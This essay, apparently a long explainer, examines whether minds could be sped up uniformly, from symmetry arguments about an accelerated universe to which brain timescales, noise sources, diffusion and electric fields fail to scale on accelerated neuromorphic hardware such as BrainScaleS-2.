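A more careful demon would leave every dimensionless constant at its old value. No measurement could then reveal the change, because by Buckingham's theorem any physical law is equivalent to a relation among dimensionless ratios. Bergson was also right that the numbers in the formulae would stay the same. If everything runs twice as fast, G is four times as large in old seconds, but each second on the clocks is now half as long. The two changes cancel because the units of G contain "per second squared".

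### A ship, a planet and a universe

Here, a symmetry of a theory is a change that turns any history the theory allows into another that it allows. Gryb and Sloan distinguish two kinds. A *universal symmetry* changes nothing observable, whereas a *subsystem symmetry* changes some observable things but not others.

Their first example is Galileo's ship. In a cabin without windows, butterflies fly and fish swim in their bowl in the same way whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily. Someone who goes up on deck can tell the difference by looking at the shore. Changing the ship's velocity alone is therefore a subsystem symmetry, while giving everything, including the shore, the same extra velocity is a universal one.

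The same is true of the rescaled orbit. If one planet moves to an orbit 63% as large, the orbit keeps its shape, but a comparison with the other planets shows that its year has halved. Gryb and Sloan then imagine a universe that contains only two bodies and some infinitely distant stars that mark directions. There is now nothing to compare the distance between the two bodies with, so the rescaling makes no observable difference.

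In another version, one of the bodies is an Earth with a fixed radius and a steady spin. Its inhabitants can measure their distance from the Sun in Earth radii and their year in rotations of the Earth. Both numbers stay the same if the rescaling includes the Earth's radius and rotation, but change if it leaves them out. Gryb and Sloan add that no real clock is completely separate from the system it measures. For example, tides raised by the Moon affect the Earth's rotation.

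The careful demon's doubling would be a universal symmetry if a symmetry is allowed to change constants such as the gravitational constant G. In Gryb and Sloan's example, the strength of gravity stays fixed.

### Is there a speed of everything?

Philosophers of physics disagree about how to treat the constants, mostly when debating mass. Absolutists hold that each object has a mass in its own right, while comparativists hold that only the ratios between masses are real. Schmidt (2024), in *Species of structure and physical dimensions*, reports an argument from Baker about what would happen if every mass doubled. The speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity would rise by about 41%, so a projectile that would just have escaped before would now fall back. Absolute mass therefore seems to make an observable difference. Jacobs replies that the gravitational constant may have to change too. If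 it halves, the escape speed stays the same. Schmidt quotes Martens's view that the answer depends on the laws of nature and on how we interpret the constants in them.

A change that nobody can detect might still be real. Muntz (2026), in *Dimensional Analysis is a Gauge Theory*, thinks we should treat two descriptions as equivalent if they differ only by a rescaling like Poincaré's. Barbour and Lourenço (2026), in *Gravity Without Absolutes*, go further. They describe the history of a universe as a series of shapes, meaning arrangements of particles in which only angles and ratios of distances count. As long as the shapes change continuously, we could recover their order even after shuffling them. Barbour and Lourenço regard duration as a human artefact. On their view, Bergson's demon would have nothing to speed up, because nothing in the series corresponds to a speed at which the universe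 passes through it.

This is a research programme rather than established physics. Barbour and Lourenço have worked it out mainly for particles under Newtonian gravity, and they say much remains to be done. In *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025), Gryb makes a related but less sweeping proposal, arguing that the overall size of the universe has no empirical content but the rate at which that size changes does.

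If Barbour and Lourenço are right that absolute duration doesn't exist, felt duration can't depend on it. If they are wrong, it might, but then everyone's experience could have halved in length last night and no one could find out. So it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have that felt duration depends on absolute duration.

### From the whole universe to one mind

People who think that the real length of an experience matters usually mean its length by an ordinary clock, not this kind of absolute duration. One such claim is that a conscious experience needs at least 100 milliseconds. In a universal speed-up the clocks accelerate too, so the experience still measures 100 milliseconds and the claim implies that nothing changes. If the mind alone runs at k = 1,000, the same brain activity takes 0.1 milliseconds by an unchanged clock, and the claim implies that the experience is lost.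 The universal case therefore gives us no reason to reject the claim.

Even if no one would notice everything speeding up together, we can't infer that a mind sped up alone would notice nothing. It could compare itself with the rest of the universe, as a passenger on a ship can detect its motion by watching the shore. Shutting out the view hides a ship's steady motion because such motion is a symmetry of the laws of physics, so everything in the cabin happens as it would at rest. Speeding up a brain is not a symmetry if its size, its mass and the physical constants stay fixed. Some of its ratios must change, such as those involving the speed of light or electrical noise. Even in a sealed room, a fast mind could therefore differ from a slow one if those ratios affect its activity.

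## Which timescales of a brain must change together?

The model neuron we rescaled earlier had four durations, all between 1.5 and 15 ms. A living brain also depends on much slower processes, up to the daily cycle of sleep and waking, which takes almost a hundred million times as long as a spike. Speeding up only the neurons' electrical activity would leave most of these processes at their old pace.

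### From a millisecond to a day

The fastest processes are those of the model neuron and its spike, which lasts about a millisecond. A spike can reach a neighbouring neuron in less than a millisecond but may take tens of milliseconds to reach a distant part of the brain.

Learning depends on a timing window of a few tens of milliseconds. At many synapses, a signal that arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires strengthens the connection, and one arriving shortly afterwards weakens it. Two other processes work over tenths of a second. Adaptation makes a neuron respond less and less to a constant input, and short-term plasticity briefly strengthens or weakens a synapse after heavy use.

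Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how groups of neurons respond, often for seconds or minutes. Gene expression, in which a cell uses its genes to make proteins, takes about an hour and helps memories last. Homeostatic regulation adjusts a neuron's sensitivity over hours or days to keep it from falling silent or firing constantly.

The table gives one round figure for each process, though the real values vary widely between types of neuron.

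| Process | Typical value | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike width | 1 ms | 1 µs | 0.1 µs | Affects how strong a signal each spike passes on |
| Synaptic time constant | 5 ms | 5 µs | 0.5 µs | Sets how long one signal keeps acting |
| Membrane time constant | 10 ms | 10 µs | 1 µs | Determines which signals add up |
| Conduction delay between distant areas | 10 ms | 10 µs | 1 µs | Limits how closely areas can work in step, for example in matching a voice to a face |
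| Timing window for synaptic change | 20 ms | 20 µs | 2 µs | Determines which events the brain learns to connect |
| Adaptation | 0.2 s | 0.2 ms | 20 µs | Makes unchanging sights and sounds fade |
| Short-term plasticity | 0.5 s | 0.5 ms | 50 µs | Keeps a trace of the last moment, such as the start of a word |
| Surge of a neuromodulator | 1 minute | 60 ms | 6 ms | Changes alertness, motivation and mood |
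| Gene expression | 1 hour | 3.6 s | 0.36 s | Helps turn an experience into a lasting memory |
| Homeostatic regulation | 1 day | 86 s | 8.6 s | Keeps firing rates in a workable range |
| Daily cycle | 1 day | 86 s | 8.6 s | Governs sleep, and with it memory and mood |

Mental functions don't divide neatly between the rows. According to *Metastable States of Multiscale Brain Networks* (2018), researchers typically associate intervals from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds with perception and movement, but also learning, thinking and emotion.

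### Signals that arrive late

A spike that travels from one BrainScaleS-2 chip to another passes through three digital routing chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured a trip time of 0.9 to 1.3 µs, which does not shrink if the neurons run faster. A fixed delay of 1 µs therefore corresponds to 1 ms of biological time at k = 1,000 and 10 ms at k = 10,000.

At k = 1,000, the trip takes about a tenth of a membrane time constant, no longer than many connections in a real brain take. If the original connection has a delay of 10 ms, engineers could match it by holding the spike back for another 9 µs or so. But they can't deliver a spike faster than the link carries it, so the shortest delay they can reproduce is k times the latency of the link. That is 1.3 ms at k = 1,000 and 13 ms at k = 10,000, which is far too long for neurons that are close neighbours in the original.

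The longer delay could reverse what a network learns. Suppose a spike from neuron A normally reaches neuron B 5 ms before other inputs make B fire, so the connection from A to B gets stronger. With an extra delay of 1 ms, the spike still arrives 4 ms early, but with an extra 10 ms it arrives 5 ms after B fires, and the connection gets weaker.

Rhythms are sensitive to delays too. Groups of neurons often fire together about 40 times a second, and are easier to excite in one part of each 25 ms cycle than in another. A 1 ms delay is 4% of a cycle, but a 10 ms delay is 40%, so a signal sent when the neurons are easiest to excite would arrive close to when they are hardest to excite.

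Ilmberger and Schemmel therefore consider the latency between chips the most important thing to optimise in their system. The high-speed links account for only 0.3 µs of it. About 60% of the delay in the routing logic comes from passing signals between circuits that run on different clocks. Connecting 120 chips would add roughly another 0.4 µs. Lowering k to 500 would make a 1.3 µs delay act like 0.65 ms.

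### Memory and mood at the wrong pace

In BrainScaleS-2, digital processors handle changes slower than short-term plasticity. Schemmel and colleagues explain that the first-generation system could learn only by a rule based on the timing window, which they considered a weakness from the start. On the newer chip, each synapse still has a circuit that measures the time between incoming and outgoing spikes, but a program determines how the measurement is used.

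*Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) describes one such program, which trains a network to play a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The processor calculates a reward based on how well the network has aimed its paddle and compares it with the recent average. It then changes each synapse in proportion to the difference and to the synapse's record of recent spike timing. The reward is a single number that stands in for the chemistry of a neuromodulator. In another experiment, the program uses a homeostatic rule to limit firing rates and periodically replaces weak synapses with new ones.

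These programs also have to keep pace with the neurons. In the same work's simulation of insect flight, the processor exchanged sensory and steering signals with the network every 100 µs, which is a tenth of a second in the insect's time. If the neurons ran ten times faster and the processor did not, the insect could correct its course only once a second.

Slower processes cause stranger results if they keep their old pace while the rest of the brain speeds up. At k = 1,000, a surge of a neuromodulator that takes a minute to clear would last 17 hours of brain activity, so a brief fright could leave the mind on edge all day. Making new proteins, if it still took an hour by the clock, would span about six weeks of brain activity, and most memories would probably fade before the proteins were ready. A daily cycle of 24 clock hours would last 2.7 years. At k = 10,000, these figures become a week,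 14 months and 27 years.

### What could an emulation leave out?

A process that lags a thousandfold hardly changes, so over a short run it makes little difference whether an emulation includes it or holds it fixed at its current value. A process with a time constant of one hour moves only 1% of the way to its new value in 36 seconds, and about 10% in six minutes. As a rule of thumb, leaving out a process should go unnoticed while the brain activity spans only a small fraction of that process's timescale.

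An emulation with gene expression frozen might therefore hold a normal conversation but be unable to recall it the next day. If its daily cycle were frozen, it could work normally for an hour, and we would suspect a problem only after it had gone two days without getting tired. Without homeostatic regulation, learning could gradually drive some neurons to fire constantly and others to fall silent. An emulation with any of these faults might still have a mind. People who can't form lasting memories are still conscious, though their lives are very different.

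Such faults are detectable sooner at high speed. A five-minute test at k = 1 would not reveal a missing daily cycle, but at k = 1,000 five minutes cover about three and a half days of brain activity.

Freezing a process is different from removing it. If an emulation kept dopamine at its present level, the network would at first behave as before, whereas leaving dopamine out would immediately change how neurons that depend on it respond. An emulation can also replace a slow process with a calculation, as BrainScaleS-2 does, provided it updates the result often enough. This is easier for slow processes than for fast ones, because even at k = 10,000 a digital processor can carry out millions of steps in the 0.36 seconds that represent an hour.

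### Warming a crab's stomach rhythm

Living nervous systems also change speed when they get warmer or colder. The factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C is called its Q₁₀. Warming doesn't speed up a neuron uniformly, because its processes have different Q₁₀ values. For the opening and closing of the channels that carry current through the membrane, Q₁₀ is usually between 2 and 3, but it is much higher for some channels.

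In shallow water, a Jonah crab's temperature can vary between 8 and 24 °C in a single day. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues studied the neurons that drive the crab's pyloric rhythm, a stomach movement that filters food. Three groups of these neurons fire in turn, even after they are removed from the crab and kept in a dish.

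Warming seven such preparations from 7 to 23 °C raised the rhythm from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, a speed-up of about k = 4. Each group of neurons still started and stopped firing at the same fraction of the cycle. When the researchers stretched the voltage recordings from different temperatures to the same length, the curves nearly matched.

The individual parts kept their proportions much less well than the rhythm did. The ease with which current crosses one neuron's membrane had a Q₁₀ of 1.56, while the rate at which a certain potassium current switches off had a Q₁₀ of 3.78. Over a 16-degree rise, the first doubles and the second increases more than eightfold. The rhythm seems to keep its shape because some changes offset each other. For example, warming strengthens both a current that delays a neuron's next burst and another, called I_h, that brings it forward.

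*Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature* (Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) later supported this explanation. When the researchers blocked I_h with caesium, one neuron fired earlier in the cycle, and earlier still as the temperature rose. The Q₁₀ of the whole rhythm fell from about 1.75 to 1.35.

Such a balance is not automatic. Tang and colleagues also simulated 1,270 different pacemaker neurons, all of which fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, and gave the opening and closing rates of all their channels a Q₁₀ of 2. Only 60.5% kept bursting across the whole temperature range and sped up steadily with warming, while some of the others slowed down. The simulation changed how fast the channels opened and closed but not how much current they could carry, so the membrane time constant, C/g, did not shorten in proportion.

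Even the real rhythm breaks down at high enough temperatures. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes a preparation in which one of three groups of neurons stopped firing at 31 °C, another almost stopped, and the third fired continuously. The rhythm came back when the preparation cooled to 11 °C. Preparations from different animals behave alike at ordinary temperatures but fail in different ways, probably because each animal has its own mix of channels. The limit can also shift. After an unusually warm winter, the rhythm in one preparation reached almost 7 cycles a second at 35 °C before it failed.

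In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* (2022), researchers warmed only part of the crab's nervous system, the stomach neurons, and not the other nerve centres that send them signals. The slower rhythm that moves the crab's teeth did not speed up, and above about 13 °C the balance between its two phases shifted. Earlier experiments had found that temperature affected this rhythm much more. The comparison suggests that the rhythm's proportions depend on outside inputs, and that these inputs have to change along with it.

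Tang and colleagues point out that the daily clock is the best-known exception to the effects of temperature, because it runs at nearly the same speed in the warm and the cold. Warming a whole animal therefore can't speed up all its processes equally. The crab's stomach may go through four times as many cycles in a day while its daily clock barely changes speed.

### Slowing a song

A zebra finch's song repeats a motif lasting 0.5 to 1 second. Each motif contains syllables of about 100 ms, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 ms. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, tested whether one part of the brain controls all of these timescales. They attached a small electric cooling device over a region called HVC in ten birds and recorded the birds' songs while HVC was up to 6.5 °C colder than usual.

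All ten birds sang more slowly, with motifs 16.9% to 44.9% longer (k between 0.86 and 0.69). For each degree of cooling, the details within syllables stretched by 2.9%, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.1%, and the intervals between the starts of motifs by 3.2%. The silent gaps stretched by 3.7% on average, more than the syllables did. The sounds themselves changed little, as we might expect when the muscles and vocal organ stay warm.

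Cooling RA, the next region along the pathway, by as much as 10 °C had no detectable effect on timing once Long and Fee allowed for the slight cooling this caused in HVC. In anaesthetised birds, the same cooling slowed the spontaneous firing of RA neurons about 2.5-fold. So a behaviour can change speed without every process in the brain changing speed. Long and Fee suggest that neurons in HVC fire in a chain, each triggering the next, and that cooling lengthens each step.

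HVC has a left and a right half, and cooling only one slowed the song, but by less than cooling both did. The stretching was also less even. With both halves cooled, 14% of the song's elements showed no significant stretching, compared with 71% with only the left half cooled and 43% with only the right.

In canaries, the proportions hold only under limited cooling. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (2013) reports that the songs of seven males stretched as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C, but that further cooling broke many of the longer syllables into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* (2015) argues that a model in which HVC only sends commands to the regions below it can't explain this, and proposes a loop in which signals also return to HVC from elsewhere in the brain. In this model,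 cooling lengthens the bursts in HVC and delays the returning signals while the rest of the loop keeps its normal pace, so with enough cooling the timing of the parts no longer matches.

### Changing speed without changing temperature

Musicians can play a piece at different tempos although their brains stay at the same temperature. *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses* (Wang, Narain and colleagues, 2018) investigates how, using two monkeys trained to wait either 800 or 1,500 ms before moving their eyes or pressing a button. A coloured shape indicated which interval and movement to produce.

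The researchers recorded from 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, an area involved in starting and coordinating movements. Many neurons had complicated patterns of activity that stretched to fill the longer interval. The population went through much the same sequence of states for both intervals, but nearly twice as fast for the short one. Even when the monkeys were aiming for the same interval, the sequence ran faster on trials when they moved early.

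The stretching was incomplete. The researchers broke the population's activity into patterns and scored how well each one scaled, with 1 for perfect scaling. The two largest patterns, which accounted for nearly 40% of the variation, scored 0.91 and 0.97, but the third scored only 0.20. Activity also scaled well in the caudate, a deeper region that receives signals from this part of the cortex, but much less in the part of the thalamus that sends signals to the cortex.

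A simulated network that learned the same task suggests why both kinds of activity occur. A steady input set how fast the network moved through its states. Stronger input slowed the network by pushing its neurons close to their maximum activity, where they responded only weakly to one another. This input had to differ in level between the two intervals, so activity that reflected it could not just stretch in time. The time constants of the individual neurons stayed the same.

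Studies of other animals have found a similar mixture. In *Temporal scaling of motor cortical dynamics reveals hierarchical control of vocal production* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), some activity in the motor cortex of singing mice stretched or shrank with the length of the song (around 10 seconds), but other activity followed the individual notes (about 100 ms each). *Medium Spiny Neurons Mediate Timing Perception in Coordination with Prefrontal Neurons* (2025) distinguishes "scalar coding" neurons in monkeys from "absolute coding" ones. *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* (2024) traces most of rats' errors in timing an interval to a sequence of activity that ended too early.

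A brain can thus run through one sequence at two speeds while its spikes, membranes and synapses keep their usual pace. This is almost the reverse of an accelerated chip, where the components speed up and the sequence speeds up with them. It shows that some mental operations still work when their duration changes relative to the membrane time constant, at least by a factor of two. Neither these experiments nor those on crabs and finches involved a change close to a factor of 1,000.

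### Large brains and small brains

In *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013) found that most brain rhythms have nearly the same frequency in all the mammals they compared. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of up to 17,000. If two brains that far apart in volume had the same shape, distances in the larger one would be about 26 times as long, and signals travelling at the same speed would take 26 times as long to cross it. On this basis alone, a large brain might be expected to run as a slow version of a small one.

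Larger brains compensate for the distance with thicker nerve fibres and more of the fatty insulation called myelin, both of which speed up signals. The extra thickness and insulation take up a lot of room. White matter, which consists mainly of such fibres, makes up 6% of the volume of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. During sleep, slow waves of activity cross the human cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second and the rat cortex at 0.02 to 0.1 metres per second, so corresponding areas become active at similar times in both.

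Brains can change their timing. Neural circuits that control breathing produce anything from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 breaths a minute in mice. Buzsáki and colleagues think other rhythms stay the same across species because they have to fit processes whose timing hardly differs, including the summing of inputs in a neuron, the timing window for learning and the contraction of muscles.

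Brain rhythms may be constant across species because a mind needs particular durations in milliseconds, or because, as Buzsáki and colleagues propose, the rhythms have to keep their ratios to these other processes. A uniform speed-up would preserve those ratios, provided the muscles or their substitutes sped up too. Comparing species can't separate the two explanations, because evolution has kept all these timescales roughly fixed.

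The theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is an exception. It runs at 6 to 10 cycles a second in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and only 1 to 4 in humans, possibly because signals take longer to cross a larger hippocampus. A rhythm of 40 cycles a second would therefore fit 4 to 7 cycles into one theta cycle in a rodent, but 10 to 40 in a human. Mammals can evidently form memories with different ratios between these rhythms. But each species evolved with its own ratio, and a brain would have to cope with a new ratio immediately if its neurons sped up and its signal delays did not.

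## Which physical quantities fail to scale when neurons are accelerated?

An engineer who speeds up neurons by a factor of k can at least try to divide durations, such as signal delays and daily cycles, by k. Temperature, the size of molecules and the conductivity of the fluid between cells are not durations, and they stay the same. But they help determine quantities that depend on time, such as how far a molecule diffuses in one membrane time constant, and those quantities change. This affects electrical noise, the spread of chemicals and the electric fields around neurons.

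### Random kicks

A neuron's voltage fluctuates even when its input is constant. The simplest description adds random kicks to the leak:

dV = −(V/τ) dt + σ dW

Here V is the distance from the resting voltage, dW is a random kick with a variance of dt, and σ sets the strength of the kicks. In a short time dt, the kicks add σ² · dt to the variance of V, and the leak removes a fraction 2 · dt/τ of it. The two balance when

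variance = σ²τ/2

If τ becomes τ/k and σ stays the same, the variance falls by a factor of k, because a faster leak erases each kick sooner, so fewer add up. To keep the variance fixed, σ has to grow by a factor of √k, which is about 32 at k = 1,000.

Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2022) built this rule into a simulation that mimics a network on BrainScaleS-2, in *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware*. In the notation above, their noise has σ = 2 mV · √(2/τ), so the voltage fluctuates by 2 mV whatever the time constant.

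Noise from incoming spikes follows the rule without adjustment. If spikes arrive at random, r times a second, and each raises the voltage by a, then σ² is a² · r and the variance is a² · rτ/2. A uniform speed-up multiplies r by k and divides τ by k, so the variance stays the same. According to *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, this synaptic noise is the largest source of unpredictable fluctuations in a neuron, so most of a neuron's noise would scale correctly if its inputs sped up by the same factor. Billaudelle and colleagues used background spikes on BrainScaleS-2 to give a network the randomness it needed to sample from a probability distribution.

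### Heat on a capacitor

Thermal noise comes from the random motion of charges in a conductor, and does not speed up with the network. *Mitigating Imperfections in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Circuits* (2021) represents it as a random current with a spectral density of 4 · k_B · T · G, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the speed-up factor), T the absolute temperature and G the conductance. For a membrane with leak conductance g, this gives σ² = 2 · k_B · T · g/C². Since τ = C/g, the variance is

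σ²τ/2 = k_B · T/C

Speeding up a neuron by raising its conductance leaves its thermal voltage noise unchanged, because a larger leak produces a stronger random current but also drains the resulting charge faster. Speeding it up by making its capacitance k times smaller multiplies the variance of the noise by k and the size of the fluctuations by √k.

At room temperature, thermal noise is about 4.5 microvolts on a biological capacitance of 0.2 nanofarads, and about 41 microvolts on the 2.47 picofarads of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron. The chip can compensate with larger voltages, since Billaudelle and colleagues report that engineers can set its firing threshold anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 volts. If the threshold is 200 mV above rest on the chip and 20 mV above rest in the cell, the noise is about 0.02% of the gap between rest and threshold in both. Reaching a speedup of k = 1,000,000 by shrinking the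 biological capacitance alone would raise the noise to 4.5 mV, almost a quarter of the cell's 20 mV gap.

Real circuits are noisier than the formula predicts, because the transistors that imitate a leak add their own noise. For one such design, *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) finds that total thermal noise does not depend on the circuit's bandwidth, and that reducing it requires larger transistors, which have more capacitance.

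### Noise in membranes and on chips

Another source of noise in living neurons is the random opening and closing of the ion channels that carry current across their membranes. If N channels each carry a current i when open, and are open with probability p, the variance of the total current is N · i² · p · (1 − p). *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (O'Donnell and van Rossum, 2014) cites measurements in cultured hippocampal neurons, where the resulting voltage fluctuations were below 0.3 mV. The noise has a larger effect on small areas of membrane. In the paper's simulations of a squid nerve fibre, patches larger than about 400 square micrometres almost never fired spontaneously, but the rate rose steeply as the patches got smaller.

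Speeding up a membrane by multiplying its conductance by k can change its voltage fluctuations, even if its channels also open and close k times faster. The fluctuations stay the same if each channel carries k times the current. If there are k times as many channels instead, the random current grows by only √k while the membrane's resistance falls by a factor of k, so the fluctuations shrink by a factor of √k. Channels may also change shape too slowly. O'Donnell and van Rossum estimate that the change takes less than a microsecond. That is negligible compared with a 1 ms spike, but at k = 1,000 the spike lasts only a microsecond.

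BrainScaleS-2 has no ion channels, but it has other sources of noise. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) lists interference between circuits, thermal noise and the limited stability of the chip's stored analog settings. The 2 mV in Cramer and colleagues' simulation is about 50 times the thermal noise calculated above, which suggests heat accounts for little of the total. Manufacturing also leaves permanent differences between circuits that should be identical. Calibrating each neuron separately can bring its time constants to within 5% of their targets.

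Such calibration holds only near the temperature at which it was done. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a heat gun to warm a BrainScaleS-2 chip from 40 to 90 °C while it multiplied random matrices and vectors in a non-spiking mode. The random noise fell a little, but the signal fell by a slightly larger proportion. Most of the added error came from systematic drift, which varied in size and direction between neurons. Speech-recognition networks trained in simulation were most accurate on the chip near the calibration temperature.

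Matching the amount of noise in each neuron is not always enough. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) points out that a fluctuation in a shared power supply disturbs many neurons at once. Averaging over 100 neurons makes independent noise ten times smaller but does not reduce noise they all share.

Removing noise can also impair learning. Wunderlich and colleagues trained a network to play *Pong* and relied on random variation in its spikes to make it try different moves, so that it could learn which ones earned a reward.

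### Why diffusion does not keep up

A molecule drifting at random takes about L²/(2D) to cover a distance L. The diffusion coefficient, D, depends on the molecule, the fluid and the temperature. Warming water by 10 °C raises D by only about a quarter, so a thousandfold speed-up requires shortening the distance by a factor of √1,000, or about 32.

The times in the table are based on D = 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond, a typical value for small molecules in water. Obstacles in real tissue would make most of them longer.

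| Distance | Time to diffuse | Brain activity in that time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nanometres (the gap at a synapse) | 0.4 µs | 0.4 ms |
| 1 micrometre (a neighbouring synapse) | 1 ms | 1 second |
| 20 micrometres (from a blood vessel to a nearby cell) | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 1 millimetre | 17 minutes | 12 days |

A transmitter could still cross a synapse in time at k = 1,000, because the gap is narrow. At k = 10,000 the crossing would be equivalent to a 4 ms delay at normal speed, about as long as a typical synaptic time constant. Neuromodulators that spread over several micrometres would arrive far too late even at k = 1,000. Hormones travel most of the way in the blood, which takes about a minute to go round the body, so they would arrive even later unless the blood also flowed faster.

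Shrinking the tissue 32-fold would also narrow the gap at a synapse to about 0.6 nanometres, roughly the size of a transmitter molecule. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites earlier work showing that channel noise makes nerve fibres unreliable below a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. A fibre would therefore have to start out at least 2.5 micrometres thick, and many fibres in the cortex are much thinner. Shrinking also would not speed up the membrane, because capacitance and leak conductance both fall in proportion to its area, leaving their ratio, C/g, unchanged.

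A circuit avoids all this by reproducing the transmitter's effect on the receiving neuron without diffusion. On BrainScaleS-2, an incoming spike triggers a pulse of current, which a small circuit turns into an exponentially decaying signal. Billaudelle and colleagues measured decay times from 0.29 to 538 µs, depending on the settings.

This substitution covers only the synapse. *Fields or firings?* also lists diffusion through the fluid between cells as a way for neurons to affect each other without a synapse. An emulation can include this by calculating how the concentrations change. D is a number in that calculation, so the programmer can multiply it by k.

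### Electric fields between neurons

When a neuron fires, currents flow through the fluid outside it and create small voltage differences there. These can shift the membrane voltage of a neighbouring cell, an effect called ephaptic coupling.

At k = 1,000, a 40 Hz rhythm becomes a 40 kHz one. Within the membrane, the ratio of capacitive current (which charges the membrane) to leak current is 2πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the membrane's time constant. This ratio stays at about 2.5 if the time constant shrinks from 10 ms to 10 µs. In the surrounding tissue, the ratio of capacitive to resistive current is 2πfε/s, where ε is the tissue's permittivity (how readily it stores charge in a field) and s is its conductivity. *The goo that binds us* gives grey matter a conductivity of 0.276 siemens per metre and a low-frequency permittivity about a million times that of empty space. With these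 values, the capacitive current is less than 1% of the resistive current at 40 Hz, but would be eight times the resistive current at 40 kHz. The real increase would be smaller because the permittivity of tissue falls with frequency, but the balance would still shift.

The strength of the field depends on how we speed the neurons up. We assume the cells keep their size and the fluid keeps its conductivity, and we ignore capacitive currents in the fluid. At k = 1,000, the two ways of shortening the membrane time constant have opposite drawbacks.

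| | Conductances 1,000 times larger | Capacitances 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise voltage | Unchanged | 32 times larger |
| Currents across the membrane | 1,000 times larger | Unchanged |
| Voltages in the fluid outside | 1,000 times larger | Unchanged |

Simulations by Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, indicate what stronger fields would do. They modelled pairs of neurons that came within a micrometre of each other but had no synapses between them. Two Purkinje cells (large neurons of the cerebellum) began firing 5 ms apart and took about eight seconds to synchronise. When Jæger and Tveito strengthened the fields by dividing the conductivity of the surrounding fluid by ten, the cells synchronised within about five spikes. At normal conductivity, a spike in one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex,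 never made its neighbour fire, but it did when conductivity was 50 times lower. For Purkinje cells, 20 times lower was enough.

Dividing the fluid's conductivity by 20 raises the voltages outside the cells as much as multiplying the currents by 20 does. So if we sped up living tissue by raising its conductances, and the inside of the cells kept pace but the fluid did not, neighbouring neurons might start triggering each other at a k of only 20 to 50.

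### How much do the fields matter?

In an early test, Lashley put gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt any electric fields there. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and he concluded that fields were unimportant. Hunt and MacIver, who favour a field theory of consciousness, argue in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) that he misunderstood how such fields spread through tissue. They cite a later experiment in which slow waves of activity crossed a cut of up to 400 micrometres in brain tissue. Synapses cannot bridge that gap, so this is good evidence that fields can carry activity, at least for slow waves in tissue outside the body.

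Fröhlich and McCormick applied electric fields to slices of ferret cortex that produced a slow rhythm. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* reports that steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the rhythm by shortening its silent phases. Each neuron's voltage shifted only slightly, but the field acted on many connected neurons at once. Applying fields from outside can't show what the tissue's own field does, so Fröhlich and McCormick also altered that field using real-time feedback, as *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation* describes.

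*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* makes the much stronger claim that fields guide neurons in forming memories. Its evidence comes from fields computed for two brain areas during a memory task, and is less direct than evidence from cutting the tissue or changing the field. The cerebellum provides a clearer example of a field with a specific function. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* describes how the endings of basket cells form a cap around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon. The cap confines the current, which lets the basket cells rapidly inhibit the Purkinje cell through the field.

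An emulation without ephaptic coupling would lose this inhibition and some synchrony, and many spikes might come slightly early or late. A chip also has its own unintended coupling. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) lists interference from neighbouring circuits as a source of noise. This coupling depends on the chip's layout, so it may link neurons that were far apart in the brain.

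### Which mismatches matter?

For each quantity that fails to scale, we can ask whether the computation depends on it, whether engineers can re-tune it, and whether they can model it explicitly.

| | Does the computation depend on it? | Can engineers re-tune it? | Can they model it explicitly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | Hardly, if it is small compared with the gap to the threshold | Yes, with larger voltages or capacitances | They can add noise but not subtract it |
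| Ion-channel noise | Sometimes, especially in thin fibres | Only in tissue, by changing the channels | Yes, as random kicks |
| Diffusion across a synapse | Yes, through its effect on the receiving neuron | Yes, with a synaptic circuit | Yes, but a circuit is simpler |
| Diffusion between cells | Yes, for neuromodulators | Not by a large factor | Yes, on a digital processor |
| Electric fields | Probably, for timing and synchrony | Partly, through the choice of conductance or capacitance | Yes, but in detail only at great cost |

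How closely the neurons must match can depend on the task. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), the neurons on BrainScaleS-2 had to match well around half their maximum firing rate, but mismatches at very low or high rates hardly mattered.

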